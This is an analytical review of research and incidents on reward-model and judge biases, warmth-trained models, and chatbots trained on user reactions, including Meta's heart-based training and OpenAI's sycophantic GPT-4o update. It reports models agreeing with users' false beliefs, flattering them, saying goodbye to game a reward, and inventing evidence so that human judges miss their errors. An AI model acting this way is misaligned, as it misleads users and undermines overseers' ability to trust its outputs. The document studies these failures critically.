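JudgeBiasBench includes tone among the biases it covers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, built it from human-labelled pairs, 500 for each of 12 biases. They illustrate sentiment bias with two answers to a question about decimals. The correct answer begins with "Regrettably" and states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. The wrong one calls it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. A judge with a sentiment bias may prefer the wrong answer.

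Zhou and colleagues call a judge biased if its verdict changes when only a task-irrelevant feature changes. A judge that can't compare decimals makes errors whatever the tone, so those errors don't count as bias. The benchmark therefore counts only pairs that the judge ranked correctly before the rewriting. The researchers tested seven conventional reward models and eleven judges that write out their verdicts, and found substantial biases that varied by judge.

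A strong language model checked the benchmark's rewritten pairs and removed any in which the better answer seemed to have changed. If cheerful wording also influenced this model, it would have removed some of the pairs in which the wording was most persuasive, and the benchmark would understate the bias. The definition also treats tone as irrelevant to the task, which is right for a question about decimals but not for a funeral speech. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reuses 500 sentiment tests from 2025 that avoid this problem by drawing on science questions.

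The newest reward models still respond to the style of an answer, but some now penalize length instead of rewarding it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the leader on RewardBench 2 and the OpenAssistant model from the SEAL study. On school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a correct one more than twice as long. The OpenAssistant model was much more likely to score the correct answer higher when it was long. Several newer models were less likely to, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. A developer who tried to remove a preference for warmth could similarly end up with a model that rewards coldness.

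All five models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the one without the hedge higher. A reward signal like this discourages a policy from expressing uncertainty, even when it is warranted.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor agreement with the user. They took questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The OpenAssistant model had the highest rate, but one of the strong newer models reached 58%. A simple correction to the models' internal representations reduced the effects of length and hedging. It could not reduce their preference for agreeing with mistaken users without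 side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

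## Experiments on training for warmth or approval, and what happens to content

An audit of a reward model shows which finished answers it scores higher, but not how a policy's answers will change when it is trained to be warmer. That training may also change things that nobody meant to reward. To find out, researchers have to train a model and check its answers for mistakes. The most prominent study to do this for warmth used no reward signal.

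### Imitating warm answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats between users and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 answers to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts exactly the same, and checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer answers.

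The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on warm answers that were meant to contain the same facts as before. If warmth affected only wording, the fine-tuned models should have made about as many mistakes as the original ones.

The models trained for warmth made more errors than the originals. The test had 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical cases, reworded as questions about a relative), plus 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and tasks. This is large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged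 from 4% to 35%.

Users often mention their feelings or opinions when they ask a question, so the researchers added sentences to the questions. These sentences expressed an emotion or an attitude towards the chatbot, described the stakes, or gave a wrong guess at the answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
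| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the article's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

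The abstract gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points, but the article never explains how the researchers calculated it. The average increase is below 10 points on all four tasks, and the highest average in the table is 12.1. The range presumably describes individual models on particular tasks, or with particular additions to the question. For a plain question, 7.43 points is the better estimate.

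Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned the connection between warmth and error from people. People comforting a friend often soften or omit unwelcome facts, so training that makes comforting phrases more likely may also make these omissions more likely. In terms of the best-of-n example, pleasantness and usefulness would then be negatively correlated on prompts where the user is wrong. Alternatively, earlier preference training may have taught the models to favour harmony over correctness. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

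The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only these standard tests would probably have concluded that the new tone was harmless.

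The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877. In the regression, an answer with 100 fewer characters was 0.32 points more likely to be wrong, so the difference in length explains about half a point of the increase and leaves 6.99 points. Some of the words in a warm answer also express sympathy, so the space for information probably shrank by more than the length did. But the study marked answers only as right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether the correct warm answers were less complete.

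Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the examples. To check for this, the researchers made cold versions of the same answers (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained three of the models on them. The effect on errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and the type of question. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. The two open models had identical settings for both kinds of training, but GPT-4o's cold run used a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step), so its comparison is weaker.

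Asking for warmth in the prompt instead of training for it had smaller and less consistent effects. But when the user's message contained a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

### Is warmth to blame?

Training on answers rewritten to be cold is an imperfect control, because concise, direct text might help a model answer factual questions and so hide damage from fine-tuning itself. Training on the original ShareGPT answers would be a better control.

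Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset at a larger size (15,870 conversations) and fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter models on each of three versions. The first version kept the original answers, the second made every answer warm, and the third adapted the tone to the request: direct for facts and code, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medical or legal matters, and warm for personal troubles.

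The table gives the change in accuracy for each model, averaged over TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the three question sets that both studies used. The averages come from scores that Shi and colleagues rounded to two decimals.

| Model | Original answers | All answers warm | Adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −4.3 points | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |
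| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 | −5.8 |

Training on the original answers lowered performance as much as training on the warm ones, and the drop is close to the 7.43 points in the earlier study. Shi and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the task. ShareGPT consists of long, wandering conversations, while the tests use single factual questions.

Distribution shift alone doesn't explain why the earlier study's cold models, which learned from the same conversations, lost little or no accuracy. Both findings could be right, because the cold control covered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o, all much larger than the models in the table. Small models may lose accuracy after any fine-tuning of this kind, and larger ones mainly after warm fine-tuning. Only the smallest warm model lost accuracy on MMLU, which is consistent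 with this.

Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily, which changes a model more whatever the data. They trained each model once on 15,870 conversations, whereas the earlier study trained each of its models twice on 1,617. They also used double the learning rate that the earlier study used for its open models.

The two studies also marked answers differently. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and for TriviaQA they required the wording to match a reference answer. In a related project, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) avoided multiple-choice tests because models fine-tuned for warmth get worse at following the format. Some of the losses in the table may therefore reflect formatting failures rather than lost knowledge. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that a prompt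 asking for warmth raised Llama's mathematics score from 0.39 to 0.65, which they attribute to the prompt's detailed instructions helping to structure its reasoning.

Shi and colleagues next built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. They had GPT-4o answer every question either in a uniformly warm tone or in a tone suited to the subject. This time, uniformly warm training lowered accuracy on the three question sets by only 0.6 points on average. They take this as support for distribution shift, and it does show that warm training need not make a model worse at plain factual questions. But the new dataset was also less than a third as large, so the models had less training that could lower their accuracy, and it included practice questions for MedQA.

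MASK, a harder test of honesty, gives a different result. It checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, for instance when a user demands an article proving that the Moon landings were a hoax. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is more honest.

| Model | Before training | ShareGPT, original answers | ShareGPT, all warm | ShareGPT, adapted tone | Smaller dataset, all warm | Smaller dataset, adapted tone |
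|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

On the smaller dataset, which was meant to remove the mismatch, uniformly warm training left all three models less honest than they were before, and less honest than training with an adapted tone did. MASK has only 125 prompts, so a gap of up to about 0.12 between two scores could be due to chance. The gaps for Llama (0.15) and Qwen (0.29) exceed that, but DeepSeek's (0.07) does not. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that empathy is a scapegoat.

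The results don't prove that a warm tone caused the dishonesty either. GPT-4o wrote new answers for each version of the smaller dataset, so the firm answers may have contained more corrections as well as less sympathy. No version used a neutral tone. On ShareGPT, the warm versions scored higher than the original answers for all three models. A cautious reading is that a model needs examples of firm disagreement, and that an instruction to be warm everywhere removes them.

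Cheung and Yang's results suggest that the examples of disagreement can be warm. Cheung and Yang rewrote ShareGPT conversations so that the users were sceptical and blunt and the assistant's replies were warm but calming. After training on these conversations, four models were warmer and gave fewer harmful answers, although the study tested resistance to harmful requests, not factual accuracy.

The two sides of the dispute also disagree about emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 test questions. Honesty on MASK rose for every model they tested, but medical reasoning usually got worse. The untrained Llama's score on one set of medical questions fell from 0.43 to 0.29, and to 0.17 when the emotional sentence came after the question. Llama sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question, much as Anthropic's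 early models had recommended therapy.

The evidence that uniform warmth makes a model more likely to go along with mistaken users is stronger than the evidence that it makes a model worse at answering plain questions. No one has yet run a decisive experiment, which would involve training large models on original, warm and cold versions of the same answers, then testing them on questions from sad users who have the facts wrong.

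### Rewarding empathy

Training with a reward signal could do more damage than imitation, because a policy can discover warm answers that appear in no example and score well despite having little content. Shi and colleagues used a reward for empathy in a single training run on one model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The policy wrote a short analysis of the user's feelings and then a reply, and another language model scored the result on three aspects of empathy: understanding the user's point of view, expressing warmth and meeting the user's unspoken need.

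The reward combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of 1/score. For scores of 1, 1 and 0.25, the harmonic mean is 0.5, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75. A warm reply that missed what the user needed would lose a lot of reward. The judge also gave some credit for logic, efficiency and accuracy, though it had no reference answers to check facts against. Replies over 768 tokens lost points for length.

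| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Honesty (MASK) | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| School mathematics | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Programming | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The reward made replies more empathetic and left mathematics performance unchanged. The drop in general knowledge is about the smallest that 500 questions could distinguish from chance, and it may be partly due to answers that no longer matched the reference wording. The drop in honesty could easily be due to chance. These results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence that the reward reduced knowledge or honesty, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that mathematics tests are a poor guide to how training for empathy affects other areas.

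*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, based its reward on a simulated user's emotions over a whole conversation. A language model played the user, with a persona, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each of the policy's replies, the simulator estimated how the user would feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward was the final score divided by 100. This resembles the 2019 chatbot rewards based on users' moods, except that no real user was involved.

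The researchers call this reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in the score through explicit reasoning steps. The word usually describes a reward that a program can check, but here a language model judges how an imaginary person feels, and that judgement cannot be checked against any outside fact.

Training raised the policy's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, close to the scores of the best commercial models at the time. The share of failed conversations dropped from 76% to 9%. The policy, another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, changed little on general tests. Its score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics, rose from 26.7 to 28.0 in programming and fell from 70.4 to 68.6 in instruction-following.

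However, the simulator that scored the test was of the same kind as the one that supplied the reward, so the test came close to measuring the proxy. When Wang and colleagues tested the same policy with a simulated user who was more reserved and harder to satisfy, it scored 59.6. The policy had clearly learned something that carried over, but part of its success depended on the simulator. The general tests could miss damage to content, because mathematics was also largely unaffected in the study of warm rewrites, where the damage appeared with sad and mistaken users.

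Another language model rated the replies on a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), and training moved the best policy's replies from the solution end to about +4. Praise and expressions of deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare.

This isn't necessarily a failure. The policy's instructions were to improve a friend's mood, and someone with a broken heart may want to be heard before hearing suggestions. The advice also seems to have become better timed, since it lowered the simulated user's mood early in training but raised it by the end. But the reward covers only the conversation, so it doesn't measure whether the user's problem later improves. A student worried about an exam could give the policy a high score for its sympathy and still not know how to revise.

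A policy could also earn reward with stock phrases. Wang and colleagues compared policies that had to write out their thinking before each reply with policies that didn't. Those without the thinking step tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you". But one of them got the highest score for practical suggestions, 3.77, when another model judged the replies, so omitting the step didn't make every reply empty.

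Wang and colleagues also trained policies with the harder simulated user, who accepted 33% of the policy's approaches instead of 52%. The policy with a thinking step then got better at recognising unspoken feelings and worse at offering solutions. The researchers think that most conversations never reached the point where a suggestion would have been appropriate, so the policy had little chance to learn to give good advice.

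### Rewarding approval

Rewards in ordinary preference training usually measure whether raters approve of an answer, which is less specific than warmth or empathy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training improves answers or only makes them more convincing. Its 7-billion-parameter models are now well out of date, but few studies have measured both approval and correctness with human judges.

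In one task, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one policy with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, and another with one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments. In a second task, the policy wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest of the available tests. The researchers chose this reward because people checking a program usually try only a few simple cases.

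People then judged answers to 250 questions for each task, without knowing which answers came from a trained policy. They had three minutes to judge an argument and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
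| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the correctness of the answers in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on judgements of arguments, people did worse than chance at judging its answers. They also became more likely to accept wrong answers. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after this training, the share of its answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

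The policies had learned to make mistakes harder to notice. In the reading task, they invented evidence or selected only what supported their answers, and they made consistent arguments that contained subtle logical errors. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common faults that people look for. These changes did not involve warmth, and the arguments had substance, so training with a reward model corrected for tone could still produce them.

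The time limits probably made the effect larger. Several readers with no time limit can answer the reading questions reliably, which is how the dataset's creators established the correct answers. But a paid rater comparing hundreds of answers, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up after a quick read, is much more like Wen and colleagues' judges. OpenAI later had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it had become too sycophantic.

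Marking answers as right or wrong also misses replies that are pleasant but nearly empty. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adopts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for speech meant to influence people's beliefs without regard for truth. It proposes an index of how indifferent a model is to the truth and categorizes the forms this indifference takes. One category is empty rhetoric, which is fluent and superficially persuasive but has no substance. Another is weasel words, such as "many experts say", which avoid any claim a reader could check. A reply telling the owner of the yellowing plant that many experts recommend balanced, attentive care would fit both categories but still pass a test of accuracy, because it contains no false statement.

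## Deployed chatbots trained on user reactions

Wen and colleagues paid their judges extra for correct verdicts, but users of a deployed chatbot get nothing for judging carefully, and most never rate a reply. A company can still collect millions of their reactions at almost no cost. Meta and OpenAI have both used such reactions as a reward signal and described the results. Meta ran a controlled trial that randomly assigned users to different versions of a chatbot. OpenAI had to withdraw an update and published an incident report about it, which included few figures and no comparison group.

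### Choosing a reaction to reward

Users of the Meta AI assistant can press on a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the model behind the assistant to get more hearts. They wanted a reaction that was clearly positive or negative, frequent enough to learn from, and related to users' long-term satisfaction.

To check the link with satisfaction, they looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the odds of staying, P(stays) / P(leaves), and controlled for other first-day behaviour, including how many prompts a user sent. When the share of a user's first-day replies that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 1.08 times as high. For the same increase, the ratio was 1.05 for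 thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down.

These ratios are weak evidence that hearts measure usefulness. People who enjoy chatting with a machine may both give hearts freely and come back, whatever the replies contain. The effect is also tiny at realistic rates. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages get a heart, and the strongest training run raised this to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, an extra 0.028 percentage points would multiply the odds of staying by 1.08^0.0028, or 1.0002.

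Hearts are hard to use directly as a reward, since about 999 replies in 1,000 would score zero. Han and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. Its input included up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. In its million training examples, they raised the share of replies with hearts from the natural 0.1% to 10%.

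Unlike ordinary preference data, these examples don't compare two replies to the same message, so a heart may reflect the user's mood or an earlier reply. To test how much this matters, the researchers took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and trained a reward model on those replies. It predicted raters' choices only about 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs. But Anthropic's raters had judged every reply, whereas a user who leaves no heart may still have been satisfied.

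Given one reply with a heart and one without, the finished reward model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. The replies it scored highest were full of encouragement and often included a goodbye. Han and colleagues expected it to be useful only for improving tone or style.

### The trial

The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Only the weight on hearts varied between versions, with helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. At each of about 10,000 steps, the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta then ran an A/B test that randomly assigned users to a version. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

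| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in length | – | +1% | −2% |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

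The increase in hearts is the most reliable result because users were randomly assigned. The 28% increase has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%, and the 9.7% increase has one of about 1% to 19%. These intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the correct intervals are probably wider, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

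Han and colleagues report a 4% loss of helpfulness for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These are percentages of a Bradley–Terry score, and they mean little because only the gaps between scores matter. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 points implies that a typical baseline reply would beat a moderate one 52% of the time. For the aggressive version, the gap of 0.25 points implies 56%.

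By this measure, the loss in helpfulness was modest. But the helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on annotators' choices. If those annotators also liked a cheerful tone, the score would understate how much content the replies lost. The researchers don't report whether people found more mistakes in the replies.

The most visible change was in tone. The replies scored as more positive on a sentiment classifier and contained more exclamation marks. When a user expressed gratitude, the baseline wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while the version trained for hearts wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". The change lost no information in this case, since neither reply needed to contain any. The number of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where tone is a large part of what users want.

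Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies. Many such questions, like "How can I help you further?", are filler, but others matter. When a user was having a bad day, the baseline asked what was on their mind, while the version trained for hearts reassured them that tough times are temporary and listed some resources. A user with a yellowing plant would also be worse off without a question about the soil.

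The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations that had barely begun. One user typed gibberish several times and got a friendly goodbye each time. Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, though "bye" became nearly three times as common in the moderate version.

Farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The share of replies containing "bye" was about 2 percentage points higher in the aggressive version, so even if these farewells earned hearts at the same rate as those in the training data, they would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase presumably came from the cheerful tone.

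### An accurate predictor that still rewarded the wrong thing

Before the trial, Meta had good reason to trust its reward model. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average predicted chance of a heart on 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts in A/B tests. However, none of those versions had been trained directly to get hearts, so they mostly said goodbye when users were leaving.

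A user who got what she wanted may thank the chatbot and, after it says goodbye, react with a heart. The goodbye is then a sign that the conversation went well, and a reward model can use it to predict the heart. But the policy can also say goodbye after a conversation that went badly, or before one has started. This is an example of causal Goodhart, as is adding a courteous opening to a careless answer.

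The predictions still worked under optimisation. The predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the margins of error of the actual increases, although the comparison is rough because the share of hearts in the training data was changed. Training for predicted hearts did produce more hearts, but hearts were a poor proxy for usefulness, and the correlation of 0.95 had never tested whether they were a good one.

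The way Meta combined the rewards also contributed to the failure. Meta applied each reward model only to its own set of prompts. When the policy answered a prompt from the hearts set, the helpfulness reward model did not affect which of the four replies won, so a pointless farewell was not penalized for being unhelpful.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so tone would count only among replies that are already good enough. A goodbye in response to "hello" would then get no reward for predicted hearts, but a goodbye to someone who is leaving still could. The researchers left this for future work. It would also depend on the helpfulness reward model recognising unhelpful replies, even very pleasant ones.

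### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a soggy cereal café, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times).

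By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

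Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. To see how that can happen, suppose (with invented numbers) that the primary reward gives an answer 1 point for being useful and subtracts 0.5 points for flattery. Two new signals each add 0.1 points for usefulness and 0.3 for flattery. With either signal alone, an answer still loses 0.2 points for flattery and gains more for usefulness than before. With both, it gains 0.1 points for flattery, so training starts to encourage flattery.

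OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It reports no training runs that left out one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' clicks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, are more definite. They report that the company's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

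*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey, describes a method that OpenAI called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users liked the model anyway, so engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

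### Launching on good A/B tests

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test also liked the update. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI released the update because of the A/B test users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

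Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff called the winning candidate HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, but the company gave more weight to the metrics.

An A/B test reliably shows whether a new version changes what users do, but it is much weaker evidence that the version is more useful, especially when the test measures the same kind of reaction used in training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and how much people use ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs clicks, so a good result on them partly confirmed that the training had worked. Meta would have faced the same problem if it had judged its three versions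 on hearts alone, because the aggressive version would have won easily. Meta's researchers found the farewells by reading replies and counting words.

It's less clear why the public reacted so differently from the users in the test. Flattery may please people the first few times and annoy them later. The people who complained may also have been a vocal minority, since a test can show an improvement on average even if some users strongly dislike the change. Or people may have noticed the flattery only after others posted absurd examples. OpenAI has not published the test data that would help decide between these explanations.

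Soon after the withdrawal, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help if the measure of satisfaction reflected whether advice had worked out. But a measure based on whether people return might have favoured HH too, since its users came back more often. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were also more willing to reuse a chatbot that had taken their side.

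OpenAI also promised to change how it decides on releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new models early. It committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B tests look good. This last promise addresses the April decision most directly, but it depends on managers being willing to block a model that users like.

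Restoring the previous version did not remove the problem entirely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the version OpenAI had restored. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Their reporting doesn't establish that training on user feedback caused these crises.

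### What companies did with user feedback afterwards

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It did not describe the changes. It said it cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about how long they stayed, but still tracked whether they returned, as a sign of usefulness.

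OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure in the other direction. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that month, was less validating, and some users complained that it felt cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and, according to Schechner and colleagues, told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

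OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, and that some protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Their attachment is evidence that people value a warm manner, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o gave them better advice.

Meta has published a more technical reassessment. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The purpose of these chats is entertainment and company, so a charming reply may be exactly what a user wants. Even so, the researchers concluded that models trained to predict users' reactions are unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They found four biases:

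- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor favours flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can do well by recognising the type of conversation.
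- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.

The preference for flattery and the neglect of clarifying questions can directly change which reply scores highest. Relying on the type of conversation or the user's earlier mood is less harmful when a reward model compares several replies to one message, because both are the same for every reply. But a predictor that relies on this context may have learned little about what makes one reply better than another.

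As in the earlier heart experiment, the reactions had seemed reliable beforehand. In a small study, predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up agreed closely with Nie and colleagues' main reward model about which versions were better. That model was trained on the choices of trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The researchers now use the predicted reactions only as an additional score when selecting replies for fine-tuning.

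This makes the reactions less influential, but selecting replies is not safe in itself. Han and colleagues' policy also learned from selected replies, the best of four, and still learned to produce the farewells over thousands of rounds. Reactions now count for less in the total score, which probably matters more than the training method.

Version 12 of the character model shows that a reward model based on annotators' judgments can fail too. Before each release, the researchers measured how often their reward models scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's. For successful versions, the figure was usually 50% to 65%. For version 12, it was 70.7% with the reward model trained on conversations with the public, but only 43.7% with the one trained on internal conversations. In a week-long A/B test, activity per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who were active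 hardly changed. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. They base this limit mainly on one failure, so the exact number is uncertain, but later versions that stayed within it raised engagement again.

The A/B test detected over-optimisation here, but OpenAI's did not. This may be because users tired of version 12 within the week, while people in OpenAI's test enjoyed being flattered. An engagement test can catch a change that bores or irritates people, but it may miss one that they like and that misleads them.

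### The goblins

A reward for tone can also affect answers it was not meant to cover. OpenAI found that its newer models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins because of such a reward. That reward came from OpenAI rather than from users' reactions, but a habit that users rewarded would spread in the same way.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff investigated complaints that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was overfamiliar. They checked how often the model used certain words and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and much of it was in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge.

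The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The part of the personality's instructions that OpenAI published doesn't mention goblins, so the instructions alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

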